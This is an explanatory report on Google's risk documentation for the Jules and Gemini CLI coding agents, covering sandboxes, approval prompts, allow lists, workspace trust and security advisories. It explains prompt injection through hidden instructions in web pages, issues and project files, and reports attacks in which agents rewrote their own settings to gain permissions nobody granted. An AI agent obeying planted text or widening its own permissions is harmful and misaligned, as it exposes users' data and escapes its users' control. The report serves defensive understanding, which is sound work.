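# Google's risk documentation for the Jules and Gemini CLI coding agents

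## What the two agents do and what counts as risk documentation

Jules and Gemini CLI are coding agents that Google released in 2024 and 2025 and began to retire in 2026. A coding agent is an AI system that reads, edits and runs code by itself to carry out a task, such as fixing a bug or writing tests. An agent can do damage through ordinary mistakes, such as deleting the wrong file, and an outsider who finds a way to steer it can do much more. Risk documentation means anything a developer publishes about what can go wrong with a product and what limits the harm. For these agents, it is spread across launch posts, help pages, legal terms and security notices.

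Jules worked on projects stored on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. Each project there has a repository, a folder with the full history of its changes. The user described a task and could do something else while Jules worked. *Build with Jules, your asynchronous coding agent* (Korevec, 2025) explained that Jules copied the repository into a virtual machine, a simulated computer on Google's servers, and worked on the copy. At the end it showed the user its plan, its reasoning and a diff, a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code. The changes then went back to GitHub, typically as a pull request, a proposal that somebody reviews before merging it. Google soon gave Jules more sources to read. According to Google's *Changelog* (2025), from 26 June 2025 users could start a task by labelling a GitHub issue (a note that reports a bug or asks for a feature), and from 8 August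 Jules could search the web without being asked.

Gemini CLI runs on the user's own machine. CLI stands for command-line interface, a text window, or terminal, where developers type commands. Mullen and Salva (2025) introduced it in *Gemini CLI* on 25 June 2025 as an open-source agent that handles files, runs commands, searches Google and connects to outside tools. The Gemini models behind it are not open source. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025), in *Gemini CLI*, counted it as the third "terminal agent" from a large AI laboratory that year, after Anthropic's Claude Code in February and OpenAI's Codex CLI in April. Users can also run it in headless mode, with nobody present to answer its questions, from a script or a GitHub Action. A GitHub Action is a packaged job that GitHub runs automatically, for example when someone opens an issue. Google supplies one built on Gemini CLI, and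 The Decoder reported in *Google launches AI coding agents Jules and Gemini CLI for GitHub Actions* that it responds to new issues and pull requests in the background.

### Why the location matters

Jules runs commands in a virtual machine that Google sets up afresh for each task, so an outsider who managed to steer it would not find the developer's personal files, browser passwords or other projects there. The attacker could still reach the copy of the repository, including any password or access key left in it. Google announced in *New ways to build with Jules, our AI coding agent* that users could also give the agent environment variables, which are named values that programs read as they run and that often hold keys. The attacker could send stolen material out over the machine's internet connection, and a bad change could reach the real project if the reviewer of the pull request missed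 it. Google's *FAQ* for Jules asked users to take the same precautions as on "any public or shared compute surface" and to keep secrets out of their repositories.

The same attacker gains much more access on a laptop, because a program started in a terminal normally has all the rights of the person who started it. It can open their documents, their saved logins for cloud services and the code of every other project on the disk, and it may be able to reach an employer's internal network. Nothing wipes the machine when the task ends. SiliconANGLE's *Google introduces Gemini CLI* (2025) called the command line "the most fraught with risk" of the ways to work with a computer, but its example was a typing error that makes a command fail, and the greater concern is commands that succeed.

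Even so, the cloud agent is not safer in every respect. Jules worked unattended by design, whereas a Gemini CLI user is usually present and can refuse a step. A Gemini CLI job inside a GitHub Action also runs with no one watching, and its permissions may be dangerous because such jobs often hold keys that let them alter the repository.

### How an outsider gets in, and what stands in the way

Most attacks on coding agents begin with prompt injection, in which an AI reads instructions hidden in other material and follows them as if its user had given them. For example, someone might ask an AI assistant to summarise a recipe from a website whose owner has added a line in tiny pale type asking any AI reader to praise the owner's cat. The assistant summarises the recipe and also praises the cat, because it receives the request and the web page as one stream of text and has no dependable way to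 tell which sentences came from its user.

With a coding agent, the hidden line might be in a bug report, a web page or a project file. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) reviewed the first fifteen of a series of daily reports by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, which covered ten products from several companies, including Jules. Willison wrote that every attack in them "starts with exposing an LLM system to untrusted content" (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind these agents). Google's agents therefore shared this weakness with their competitors, and Willison doubted that users could realistically avoid all untrusted text.

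A prompt injection that only produces harmless text is a nuisance. It is more serious when it exposes a command-execution flaw, which lets an outsider run commands on the machine where the agent works. Security notices often call this "remote code execution". Such a flaw need not involve the model's judgement, since an agent may load a project's configuration files before the model has read anything.

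Developers use several safeguards. One is the approval prompt, in which an agent asks its user before it runs a command. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, noted that terminal agents ask for confirmation before they edit files or run commands, and its entry *Gemini CLI* records the same for Google's agent. People tire of answering, however, so an agent usually also has an allow list of commands or tools it may use without asking. One badly chosen entry, or a faulty check of what matches an entry, can therefore let a dangerous command run without approval. Willison also described attacks on other companies' agents in which the agent rewrote its own settings and so gained permissions that nobody had granted.

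A sandbox is an enclosed environment that limits which files and networks a program can reach. Unlike an approval prompt, it still limits the damage after the user has approved the wrong thing. Users of Gemini CLI can switch one on, but Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* cautioned that doing so "reduces but doesn't eliminate all risks". Korevec's statement in the early Jules material that "Jules doesn't need a sandbox" can mislead readers, because she meant that Jules worked on real projects rather than toy examples. Jules's virtual machine was itself a sandbox in the security sense, although it had open access to the internet.

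Gemini CLI also has a workspace trust setting, which controls whether it applies configuration files found in a project folder. A folder downloaded from a stranger may contain such files, and the setting is meant to stop them from taking effect unnoticed.

### Where a reader can find out about the risks

Mullen and Salva devoted most of their launch post to features and free usage limits. On security, they noted that developers can inspect the open code and "verify its security implications", which is true but difficult for a newcomer. In a newsletter that month, Google (2025) summarized the safeguards as "Human in the Loop for oversight", presumably a reference to approval prompts. The technology site 9to5Google gave slightly more detail in *Gemini CLI brings Google's AI agent to your terminal for free* (2025), reporting that users have to confirm actions at first and that the sandboxing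 has several layers. Users had to go to the help pages to learn what happens after those first confirmations, which is the part that matters most for security.

Help pages are more detailed and often blunter. In the Jules FAQ, Google wrote "You are responsible for the code you run" and reminded users to review files other than code, because the agent reads those too. But help pages rarely carry dates, so readers cannot tell when a warning first appeared. Some of the text is also out of date. The same FAQ described Jules as being in public beta and, a few lines later, as having several subscription plans. According to the changelog, the beta ended on 6 August 2025, the day Google introduced the plans, so Google evidently updated only one of the two paragraphs. The changelog is dated, but Google used it to announce features. It attached no security note to the entries on issue labels and web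 search, though each feature gave strangers a new way to put text in front of the agent.

A README is the front page of a software repository. An early version, Google's *Gemini CLI*, ends with a pointer to Google's process for reporting flaws and a note that Google manages all advisories on GitHub. A later README links to pages on sandboxing, trusted folders and Google's security policy. Its installation instructions include a warning, easy for a hurried reader to miss, that Google does not fully vet the preview versions it releases each week.

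Terms of service and privacy notices address another concern, namely who may store, review or train on the code a user submits. Google's *Gemini CLI* page of licence terms and privacy notices directs users to different documents depending on how they sign in and whether they use a paid or unpaid service. Two colleagues running the same program on the same project can therefore have different rights over what happens to their code.

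Once a flaw is known, the most useful document is the security advisory, a vendor's public notice of the flaw, its severity and the version that fixes it. GitLab's *Gemini CLI* (2026), an entry in a public advisory database, is dated 24 April 2026 and lists the flaw under the GitHub-assigned identifier GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g. The security company Corgea's *Gemini CLI* lists the same flaw as CVE-2026-12537, with a CVSS score of 10.0. A CVE number is a public identifier that lets people at different companies refer to the same flaw. A CVSS score rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10, based on how bad an attack could be and how easily someone could carry it out. A high score does not mean that anyone has carried out an attack. Advisories are also limited because a company writes them only for problems it accepts as flaws.

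For that reason, the rules of a bug bounty are worth reading even for people who will never report a flaw. A bug bounty pays outsiders for the reports of flaws it accepts, and its rules show which problems a company regards as its own to fix and which it leaves to the user. Staufer and colleagues found a bug bounty, or at least a channel for reporting flaws, for 18 of their 30 agents, including Gemini CLI.

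### Documents about models and documents about products

The remaining two kinds of document report on tests. A model card is a developer's short report on a model's abilities, tests and limits. A system card is a longer safety report on a model or product as released, and it includes test results.

A risk report on a model differs greatly from one on a product built on it. The model is the trained network that takes in text and produces more text. The product adds the tools, approval prompts, allow list, default settings and the machine on which everything runs. In mid-2025 both Jules and Gemini CLI used Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a single model card applied to an agent in a Google virtual machine and to an agent on a user's laptop. A reader might learn from a model card how well the model writes code or how it did on safety tests, but testing the model alone cannot show whether Gemini CLI asks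 before deleting a file, because that depends on the product. Staufer and colleagues similarly argue that safety-critical behaviour comes from planning, tools, memory and policies as well as the model's capabilities. Models and products also change at different speeds. Google released a new stable version of Gemini CLI every week, and any release could change a safeguard while the model stayed the same.

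Staufer and colleagues found agent-specific system cards for only four of the 30 products: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, which operates a web browser. Their entry on Gemini CLI's safety evaluations refers readers to the cards for the underlying models, and they found no third-party testing. Such gaps were common, and 25 of the 30 agents had no published results from internal safety tests. The researchers relied on public documents up to the end of 2025, did not test the agents, and received substantive corrections from the developers of only four. Still, the survey suggests that anyone who wanted to know about Gemini CLI's safeguards had to gather the information from help pages and advisories.

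### Main events, December 2024 to November 2026

- December 2024: Google introduces Jules through Google Labs, its outlet for experiments.
- 19 May 2025: Google opens Jules to the public as a beta. Korevec's post about it followed a day later.
- 25 June 2025: Google releases Gemini CLI as a preview.
- June and July 2025: The security company Tracebit reports a flaw in Gemini CLI, and Google responds.
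- 6 August 2025: Google takes Jules out of beta.
- 13 to 15 August 2025: Rehberger publishes three reports on Jules.
- November 2025: Google launches Antigravity, a software development platform built around AI agents.
- 10 December 2025: Kulkarni (2025), in *New updates make Jules a proactive AI partner*, announces tasks that Jules suggests itself or runs on a schedule.
- 24 April 2026: The advisory with the score of 10.0 appears, for Gemini CLI and its GitHub Action.
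- 19 May 2026: Google announces that Antigravity CLI will take over from Gemini CLI, as Virtualization Review, in *Google Moves Gemini CLI Into Antigravity CLI as Agent Platform Expands* (2026), reported.
- 18 June 2026: Gemini CLI stops working for personal accounts. Customers with business licences or paid API keys (access codes that Google bills by use) keep it.
- 29 October 2026: Google announces that it will gradually close Jules and move its abilities into Antigravity, according to Europa Press, in *Google anuncia el cierre de su agente de codificación Jules* (2026).

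## Jules from preview to public beta, December 2024 to July 2025

Google first announced Jules on 11 December 2024, towards the end of a long post about its new Gemini 2.0 Flash model. In that post, *The next chapter of the Gemini era for developers*, Basu Mallick and Korevec (2024) described Jules as an experimental agent for Python and JavaScript tasks. At first only "trusted testers" selected by Google could use it, and Google planned to admit other developers in early 2025. Basu Mallick and Korevec came closest to discussing safety in a bullet point headed "Full developer control", where they explained that users could review Jules's plans, ask for adjustments and decide whether to merge its code. They did not discuss where the code would run, who could see it or what might go wrong.

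Google may have told its testers more in private. The post gave one test result, for a research agent built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The agent scored 51.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, partly by sampling hundreds of possible solutions to choose from. The score measures how often an agent fixes bugs, so it doesn't show how safely Jules worked.

By 19 May 2025, anyone could join Jules without a waiting list wherever Google offered Gemini. By 30 May, according to Google's changelog, each user could run 60 tasks a day, five of them at once. Korevec gave the first assurances about security and privacy in her post on the public beta. She wrote that Jules ran in a "secure" virtual machine, was "private by default" and did not train on private code, and that the user's data "stays isolated within the execution environment". Neither her post nor the changelog's launch entry,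 Google's *Jules is here* (2025), named any risks, although both described an agent that installed software and changed real projects.

### One task from start to finish

According to Google's help pages, users signed in, accepted a privacy notice and connected a GitHub account before their first task. An early version of *Getting Started* said they could choose "all or specific repos". Google's *Managing tasks and repos* says that Jules can reach only the repositories its user allows. This limits the harm a manipulated agent can do. But Google did not recommend the narrower choice or say whether a task on one project could reach the others that the user had authorised.

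Google then started a new virtual machine for the task. The early version of Google's *Environment setup* described the machine as "secure" and "short-lived", and said "Jules runs a clean environment each time." A clean start limits how long an attack can last, since a malicious program that got in during one task would be gone by the next. Google did not specify how long the machine lasted or explain what made it secure.

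In an early version of *Environment setup*, Google promised a clean environment. That version probably predates 18 July 2025, because its list of installed tools lacks Bun, a program for running JavaScript that Google added that day. On 5 August Google introduced snapshots, which are copies of a machine saved after its setup script has run. Later tasks on the same repository start from the snapshot. By July 2026 the page had a section on snapshots and no longer contained the line about a clean environment. Snapshots save time on complicated projects, but they weaken the protection that a fresh machine gives, because a malicious package in the snapshot would be present in every later task. The newer page has no warning about this and no schedule for refreshing snapshots.

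Jules copied the repository into the machine, starting from a branch (one of several parallel versions of a project) that the user had picked. Working on a copy protects well against ordinary mistakes, because the original on GitHub would still be intact if Jules deleted a folder. It does not keep the contents secret, and an ordinary copy of a repository includes its history, so a password that somebody deleted last year may still be in it.

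According to Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback*, Jules installs a project's dependencies, the packages of other people's code that the project needs to run, before it presents a plan. Installing a package often runs some of its code. Approving the plan therefore does not protect the user against a bad package, which may already have run on a machine with an open internet connection.

On 20 June 2025, Jules began reading AGENTS.md, a file of notes for coding agents. Google presented the feature purely as a convenience, and the July 2025 version of its *Getting started* encouraged users to keep the file up to date. The newer environment page adds that Jules takes hints from this file or the README when it sets up the machine by itself. Whoever can edit those files therefore has some influence over what happens before anyone approves a plan.

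#### The plan and the changes

The plan lists Jules's proposed steps and any assumptions in plain language. The user can question it, ask for changes or approve it. This is a looser check than an approval prompt in a terminal, because the user approves a description of the work without seeing each command before it runs.

The user's approval was also optional. According to Google's page on plans, if the user navigates away, Jules "will eventually auto-approve the plan", so there is "no need to babysit". Google did not state how long the timer runs. The page is undated, so it is unclear whether the timer existed when the beta opened. A new user who read only the getting-started page would have learned that they could review the plan before any code changed, but not that Jules might proceed without their approval.

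Google later added a second agent that critiques and refines every plan that no person has to approve, as described in *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (26 January 2026). Google reported that this agent cut the rate of failed tasks by 9.5%, which is a measure of reliability. It published no figure for harmful plans that the agent had stopped.

Once work began, the user could follow an activity feed, send corrections and pause the task. Google's guidance on problems at this stage, *Errors and failures*, attributes most failures to incomplete setup scripts, vague requests, unusual projects and processes that never finish. It has no advice for a user who suspects that someone has interfered with a task.

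The user's main view of the result was the diff, and according to Google's *Reviewing code changes*, the diff editor shows only files that Jules added to or modified. A command that sent a file to a stranger's server would change nothing in the project, so it would not appear there. The activity feed is a better place to look, since it records steps, outputs and errors. However, a user who had been away would have to read back through it, and Jules itself writes the descriptions in it.

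#### The pull request

Google wrote in the launch entry that Jules "opens a pull request", but during the beta the user had to do part of this by hand. According to the early version of Google's *Running Tasks with Jules*, the user clicked a button to create a branch and then opened the pull request on GitHub. Willison's first attempt, described in *6 posts tagged “jules”* (2025), is consistent with this. On 19 May he pasted a discussion from one of his own projects into Jules on his phone, and the branch Jules produced led to a pull request. Its tests were failing, and he had not yet reviewed it in full. Google added a button for opening pull requests directly on 4 August. According to the newer version of *Running Tasks with Jules*, when a task begins with a labelled GitHub issue, Jules posts a link to the finished pull request without any further step by the user.

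The strongest safeguard in the documented design was that somebody had to merge Jules's code before it entered the main version of a project. This safeguard depended on someone reading the changes. Jules was listed as the author of its commits (saved sets of changes), but a user who opened the pull request by hand was listed as the request's author, so a colleague glancing at the top of the page might not have realised that an agent had written the code.

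Some harm can also occur before the merge, because many projects run GitHub Actions jobs, which often hold keys, on each new pull request. In July 2025, GitHub's help page for its Copilot agent said that when Copilot added changes, these jobs would not start until a person approved them. GitHub asked users to inspect the changes first. Google's pages on running tasks and reviewing code had no equivalent warning.

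Amplifying sampled 120 Jules pull requests that people had merged between 30 July and 28 August 2026, which gives a little evidence of how people used this last check. Someone other than the author had reviewed 22.5% of the requests on GitHub, and 12.5% of those in repositories that belonged to companies or had at least ten stars (GitHub bookmarks). The sample is small and comes from a year after the beta. The figures would also exclude any developer who read the diff inside Jules and merged the request without leaving a formal review. Still, they suggest that a second person often did not look at the changes.

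### The FAQ's security answer

Google's most direct account of the risks is one answer in the Jules FAQ. Google calls the virtual machine "secure" there, mentions that it has internet access, and then advises users to treat it like a public or shared computer. People are careful on shared computers because they do not know what else is running on them, but Jules gets its own machine for each task. Google did not explain why a secure private machine needs the same care.

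"Secure" most likely refers to isolation between users. Many virtual machines can share one physical computer, and the software that runs them stops programs in one from reading the memory or files of another. Unless that software has a flaw, another Jules customer cannot open your project, and a malicious package in your task cannot get into theirs or into Google's systems.

Isolation of this kind does not stop ordinary internet traffic. If a company asks Jules to fix a bug in an unreleased product and Jules installs a malicious package, the package can upload the source code, and any password it finds in a settings file, to an outside server. This can happen without any breach of the isolation between customers, because the machine is supposed to have internet access. Deleting the machine afterwards does not bring the data back. Text that comes in over the same connection may also contain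 instructions for the agent. Korevec's assurance that data "stays isolated within the execution environment" therefore holds against other customers, but data can still leak over an open network.

An agent needs an internet connection to download packages or look up documentation, but packages can be installed before the agent starts work offline. When Willison tried OpenAI's Codex on 3 June 2025, his setup script installed a database, and he left "Agent internet access" off while the agent worked. The agent still produced a fix with a passing test. Neither the Jules FAQ nor either version of the environment page mentions a comparable setting or a list of sites the machine may connect to.

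Other companies have documented the same kind of machine more precisely. In 2026 the French AI company Mistral listed what its coding agent's sandbox could reach, including an access token for the user's selected GitHub repositories, and what it could not, such as other users' sessions. Mistral's users could not restrict the sandbox's internet access either, but Mistral disclosed this and told them to use only test credentials or ones with minimal rights. Google's answer does not list the credentials inside a Jules machine, so a reader cannot tell from it how much an attacker would gain.

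In the rest of the answer, Google goes beyond its advice about secrets and makes users responsible for avoiding known vulnerabilities and being careful with outside packages and commands that could harm "your system, your data, or others". Cloud companies commonly hold customers responsible for what they run, and Google could hardly inspect every project. The rule makes less sense for an agent, however. A Jules user can remove a password from a repository, but Jules chooses many of the commands and may run them while the user is away.

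Google came closest to describing prompt injection in its reminder to review files other than code. It did not use the term or explain how a text file could be dangerous, so a security specialist would recognise the warning but a beginner probably would not. The answer also covers only files in the repository, not the issues and web pages that Jules could also read by August 2025.

### What Google updated, and when

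The FAQ's outdated line about a public beta was still online on 30 July 2026, almost a year after the beta had ended. The line was already outdated in November 2025, when an unofficial fan site, Jules Community's *Navigate Your Coding Journey with Jules*, reproduced it with part of the FAQ. Google's *Getting started* also still called Jules "experimental" in July 2026.

Google did revise other wording in the meantime. In the fan site's copy, Jules works "asynchronously", meaning that the user can submit a task and come back later. The official FAQ of July 2026 has "autonomously" but keeps the old explanation, so Google seems to have simply replaced one word with the other. The getting-started page changed in the same way, as did the changelog's launch entry, which had "asynchronously" in March 2026 and "autonomously" in a later copy, still dated 19 May 2025. Korevec had used both words in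 May 2025, so the edit disclosed nothing new, but it means a dated changelog entry is not necessarily what Google published on that date.

It is unclear when Google published the security answer, but it was online by 30 July 2026. The fan site left it out, but that is only weak evidence that the answer did not yet exist, because the site reproduced just six answers, half as many as the official FAQ had by then. People who joined the beta in the summer of 2025 may have been able to read Google's warning about the shared computer, or they may have had only Korevec's assurance that their data was isolated.

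## Gemini CLI's documented safeguards and sandbox, from June 2025

Gemini CLI lacked the disposable machine that Jules used, and its two main safeguards at launch were approval prompts, which were on by default, and a sandbox, which was off by default. Google's *Gemini CLI Configuration*, a settings page still online in an undated copy from 2025, describes the early rules. The copy may date from slightly after the 25 June launch, so a few details may differ from what the first users read.

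### Approval prompts and allow lists

By default, Gemini CLI showed an approval prompt before it used a tool, such as one for editing files or running terminal commands. A setting called autoAccept, which was off by default, skipped the prompt for tools that Google considered safe, such as those that only read.

Users could also choose in advance which tools the agent had. One setting listed the only built-in tools it could use, and another listed tools to remove. Google's example of the second setting removed the tool that runs terminal commands. This protects better than an approval prompt, since a tired user cannot approve a tool the agent does not have, but it also prevents the agent from running a project's tests.

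Neither setting was an allow list, because the remaining tools still needed approval. The closest option to one on the page was for MCP servers, separate programs that give agents extra tools through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. Once a user marked a server as trusted, Gemini CLI ran all its tools without asking. The broadest exception was the option --yolo (from "you only live once"), which approved every action in advance.

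Google added fuller allow lists over the following months, according to its *Gemini CLI release notes* (2026). From 29 September 2025, a list of pre-approved tools also worked in headless mode. From 1 December, users could save an "Always Allow" decision, including one for a particular terminal command. On 25 February 2026, Google deprecated `--allowed-tools`, the older option for pre-approving tools, in favour of a policy engine that applies rules written by users or administrators. The current settings page, Google's *Gemini CLI configuration*, still describes the old option without mentioning that it is deprecated.

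The current page also describes settings that make confirmation stricter. Users can list tools that always need confirmation, even if an allow list includes them, and administrators can disable both the --yolo option and the "Always allow" choices. The prompt offers to allow a tool "for all future sessions" only if the user has turned that choice on.

### When the sandbox is on

Google's answer was the same in 2025 and 2026. The sandbox is off unless the user turns it on or starts the program with --yolo. The current settings page describes four approval modes:

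- The default mode asks before each use of a tool.
- The auto_edit mode edits files without asking and asks about everything else.
- The plan mode only reads.
- The yolo mode approves everything, and it is the only one that also switches on the sandbox.

Google evidently meant the sandbox to make up for missing approval prompts, which is sensible. But an agent in auto_edit mode can rewrite files without asking, even when no sandbox is on, and headless mode does not turn the sandbox on either. People who kept the default settings had only the prompts to protect them, although Google cited the sandbox in its defence when Tracebit reported a flaw in July 2025.

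Users can also use keyboard shortcuts to switch a running session into yolo mode, which approves everything, or auto_edit mode. Google mentioned these shortcuts in an entry for 15 September 2025. It does not explain on either settings page whether a sandbox starts when the mode changes. One probably does not, since Google marks the sandbox setting as one that needs a restart. Users can check the sandbox status, which appears at the bottom of the screen by default.

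There are reasons to leave a sandbox off by default. Most of Google's sandboxing methods need extra software, and Google cautions that programs with graphical windows may not work in a sandbox. A new user whose first task fails with a permission error may well give up on the product. But the people who most need a sandbox have often never heard of it, and the launch post didn't tell them to turn it on.

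### macOS Seatbelt

Seatbelt is a sandbox built into macOS, so Mac users have nothing to install. It applies a profile that lists what a program may and may not do. Under the default profile, permissive-open, the agent can write only to the project folder and a few other folders, but it can still read most files on the computer and use the network. The 2025 version of Google's guide *Sandboxing in the Gemini CLI* described the default more loosely, saying it "restricts writes outside project directory but allows most other operations".

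Google now supplies six profiles, each with a two-part name that describes its file and network limits. The permissive profiles limit writing to the folder where the agent is working, and the strict ones limit both reading and writing to that folder. In an "open" profile the agent can connect to any site, while a "proxied" profile sends its traffic through a proxy, a program that can refuse some destinations. Google's guide does not explain how to set up the proxy, so this option suits people who already know how.

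The two "restrictive" profiles are harder to understand. Google says restrictive-open declines operations by default and allows network access, but it also describes permissive-open as denying operations by default. The sandbox guide adds only "Strict restrictions", which could be confused with the profiles named strict. A user would have to open the profile file in the source code to find out whether restrictive-open lets the agent read their Documents folder.

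### Containers and gVisor

A container is an enclosed space in which a program sees its own set of files instead of the computer's. Before Gemini CLI can use a container, users must install and start Docker or Podman, two programs that run containers. This method works on macOS, Windows and Linux. According to Google, the project folder appears inside the container, where the agent can read and change it "while remaining isolated from the rest of your system". Users can add other folders, which are read-only unless the user specifies otherwise.

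The agent can therefore still ruin the project itself. The guide does not explain what network access the container has, but it must have some, because the whole program runs inside it and has to reach Google's models. Docker containers normally have open internet access.

The container may also hold more than the guide suggests. *Gemini CLI – Sandbox Analysis Report* (2026), by the website Agent Safehouse, lists several other folders that Gemini CLI places inside it, based on a reading of the source code on 12 February 2026. These include Gemini CLI's own settings, the computer's temporary files and read-only copies of the user's Google Cloud login details. Read-only access does little to protect login details, since anyone who can read them can use them elsewhere.

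The analysis also lists the home directory without explanation. This entry is hard to reconcile with Google's description and may refer to something narrower. It also contains at least one clear mistake, the claim that Gemini CLI has no permission system for individual tool calls. However, Google's later changes support the analysis's account of the shared folders. On 15 September 2026, Google announced that it had isolated settings and temporary directories inside its sandbox containers.

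Linux users can strengthen a Docker container with gVisor. Ordinary containers share the kernel, the core of the operating system, with everything else on the computer, so a flaw in the kernel might let a program break out. gVisor intercepts a program's requests to the kernel and handles them in a separate kernel of its own. Google calls this the "Strongest isolation available". The user must install gVisor's program, runsc, configure Docker to use it and select it by name, because Gemini CLI does not detect it. gVisor makes a breakout harder, but it presumably leaves the project folder and the internet as accessible as before, since Gemini CLI starts the container through Docker in much the same way.

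### LXC

The other Linux method, LXC, is experimental. An LXC container runs a complete Linux system, and Google recommends it for tools that do not work in an ordinary Docker container, such as Snapcraft, which builds software packages. The user must install LXC, create a container and start it before launching Gemini CLI. The agent can write to the project folder from inside the container.

Everything else, including network access, depends on how the user configured the container. Google does not mention resetting the container between sessions, and a reused container could carry a malicious package from one session into the next, as Jules's snapshots could.

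### Windows

The guide's description of the Windows sandbox begins with an ellipsis and appears to be missing its explanation, leaving only a section on side effects. In that section, Google says the sandbox sets a low "integrity level" on the files and folders it needs to write to. Windows normally prevents a program with a low level from changing files with a higher one. This suggests that the sandbox mainly limits writing, but Google does not say whether the agent can read other files or use the internet. The guide lists no extra software to install.

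The low level remains on those files after the session ends unless users reset it by hand. The sandbox guide does not list this method as a value for the sandbox setting, so Windows users have to find "windows-native" on the separate settings page.

### Sandboxing individual tools

All of these methods originally enclosed the entire program. Google later added tool sandboxing, which encloses only individual actions, such as a terminal command. The program stays outside and can keep its connection to the model even if a command has no connection. The guide explains how to turn this feature off, which suggests that it is on by default, but Google's settings list gives the default as off. The settings list is probably right, because its markers show that a program generates it, whereas a person has to remember to update the guide.

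A related feature, sandbox expansion, is for commands that need more access than the sandbox allows. Gemini CLI shows the user which extra folders or network access the command needs and, if the user agrees, grants it for that one run. This is far better than turning off the whole sandbox because one command failed. However, it brings back the weakness of approval prompts, because a user who clicks without reading can give a command access that the sandbox would have blocked.

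### The same agent under three settings

Suppose a developer with a Mac keeps a project in a folder called Shop and asks Gemini CLI to fix a bug in it. While working, the agent tries to read a letter in the Documents folder, save a file to the desktop and open a web page. The table is based on Google's descriptions of the settings. "Possible" means that no sandbox stops the action, although the user may still see an approval prompt first.

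| Action | No sandbox | Default profile (permissive-open) | Strict profile (strict-open) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the letter in Documents | Possible | Possible | Blocked |
| Save a file to the desktop | Possible | Blocked | Blocked |
| Contact a website | Possible | Possible | Possible |

The default profile protects well against the agent's mistakes. An agent that misunderstands its task cannot delete the developer's photographs. The profile protects privacy much less, because the agent can read the letter and send data to a website. Someone who managed to steer the agent could obtain the letter, and the sandbox would not block it.

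With strict-open, the letter is safe, but the agent can still send out the contents of the Shop folder, including any password stored there. Only the strict-proxied profile addresses this, and only if the user's proxy refuses unknown sites.

Google's settings list makes the bottom row less certain. The setting that controls whether the sandbox may use the network defaults to "false", but the same page describes permissive-open as allowing network access. The setting may apply only to the newer tool sandboxing, but Google does not say so. A reader could easily conclude that the default sandbox has no internet access.

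### How the sandbox guide changed

The 2025 guide was short and covered two methods, Seatbelt and containers. It listed five Seatbelt profiles, two of which had names ending in "closed" and blocked all network access. The current guide lists neither of these and offers Mac users no other profile that blocks the network completely. Agent Safehouse still found both closed profiles in the code on 12 February 2026, so Google removed them later, but the release notes do not mention the removal. The profiles may never have been very useful, because a program with no network access could not have reached the Gemini model.

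Most of the additions came within a few weeks in the spring of 2026. Google announced them on these dates, though it may have updated the guide slightly before or after:

- 25 February 2026: strict Seatbelt profiles.
- 17 March: gVisor and, as an experiment, LXC.
- 24 March: a component that isolates individual tools, with a Linux sandbox based on a program called bubblewrap. The guide still does not mention bubblewrap.
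- 1 April: the Windows sandbox.
- 8 April: sandbox expansion, for Linux and Windows.
- 28 July: changes to the Seatbelt profiles and their description.
- 1 September: a block on using Docker and similar programs from inside the Seatbelt sandbox.

Until April, Windows users with personal accounts needed Docker or Podman to sandbox Gemini CLI. They then had a Windows-specific sandbox for about eleven weeks, until personal accounts lost access to Gemini CLI in June.

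It is hard to tell whether the July change added a safeguard or only changed the description. Google listed it under security, as having "aligned macOS Seatbelt profiles with the deny-default model", in which a sandbox blocks everything its profile doesn't specifically permit. The 2025 wording had suggested a profile that permitted everything except certain writes. But Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini CLI 0.53.0* (2026), a summary of the same release, describes the change as a correction to the documentation that left the intended behaviour unchanged. Under either wording the agent could read widely and use the network, so the default column in the table would be the same.

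### Workspace trust

Workspace trust, which Google calls Trusted Folders, does not appear in the 2025 settings page. Workspace trust matters because a project's own settings override the user's. Google's *Trusted Folders* describes a dialog that opens the first time someone runs the program in a folder. The user can trust the folder, trust its parent folder and everything inside that, or decline.

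Before the user answers, Gemini CLI scans the folder and lists what it found, such as custom commands, MCP servers and settings that would replace the user's own. It warns about settings that approve tools automatically or disable the sandbox. This is one of the better designs in Google's documentation because the user sees the particular risk when deciding.

If the user declines, the program ignores the project's settings file and environment variables, asks before every use of a tool and does not connect to any MCP server. It also stops loading custom commands, even the user's own. An older copy of Google's page does not mention the restrictions on MCP servers and custom commands, so Google either added them later or had not yet documented them. If Gemini CLI is connected to a code editor, the editor's own record of whether it trusts the folder overrides the user's choice.

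Google must have introduced the feature before 14 January 2026, because it announced in that day's release notes that "default folder trust" was now "untrusted". The help page still describes the feature as "disabled by default" and explains how to enable it, but the generated settings list has it enabled. Here too the settings list is more likely to be right, so the help page probably understates the protection. In headless mode nobody can answer the dialog, and earlier versions trusted the folder automatically, according to the copy of Google's advisory in Miggo's *GHSA wpqr 6v78 jr5g*. Google tightened workspace trust again on 8 September 2026 by making the check "fail-closed", which normally means that a folder counts as untrusted if the program cannot establish its status.

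Trust controls which settings take effect, but the agent can still read text in an untrusted project, so a hidden instruction in an ordinary file could reach the model.

### What the pages say about prompt injection

Both versions of the sandbox guide end with the same security note, that sandboxing "reduces but doesn't eliminate all risks". Google does not name the remaining risks, though the table suggests at least one, the loss of private data over the network. Naming it would have told users more than the general caution does.

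Neither version mentions prompt injection, and neither does the page on trusted folders. Google says the sandbox is meant to prevent "accidental system damage or data loss" and to reduce risk from untrusted code or experimental commands. Prompt injection can affect even developers working on their own code, because the agent also reads text from outside the project, but those developers might reasonably conclude from Google's description that they don't need a sandbox.

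Google's engineers knew the term "prompt injection" and were working on the problem in the code, but Google's user guides did not explain it. The July 2026 release notes report a fix for loops caused by prompt injection, and the September notes describe a way of marking where "untrusted tool outputs" came from. The settings page lists an optional checker, off by default, that uses a language model to write security rules for each request. Google describes it as protection "against unintended actions".

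### Anthropic's account of the same problem

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026), which covers Claude Code among other products, lists prompt injection as one way outsiders attack agents. In one test, prompt injection succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts, and in 5–6% when attackers could adapt their approach over a hundred attempts.

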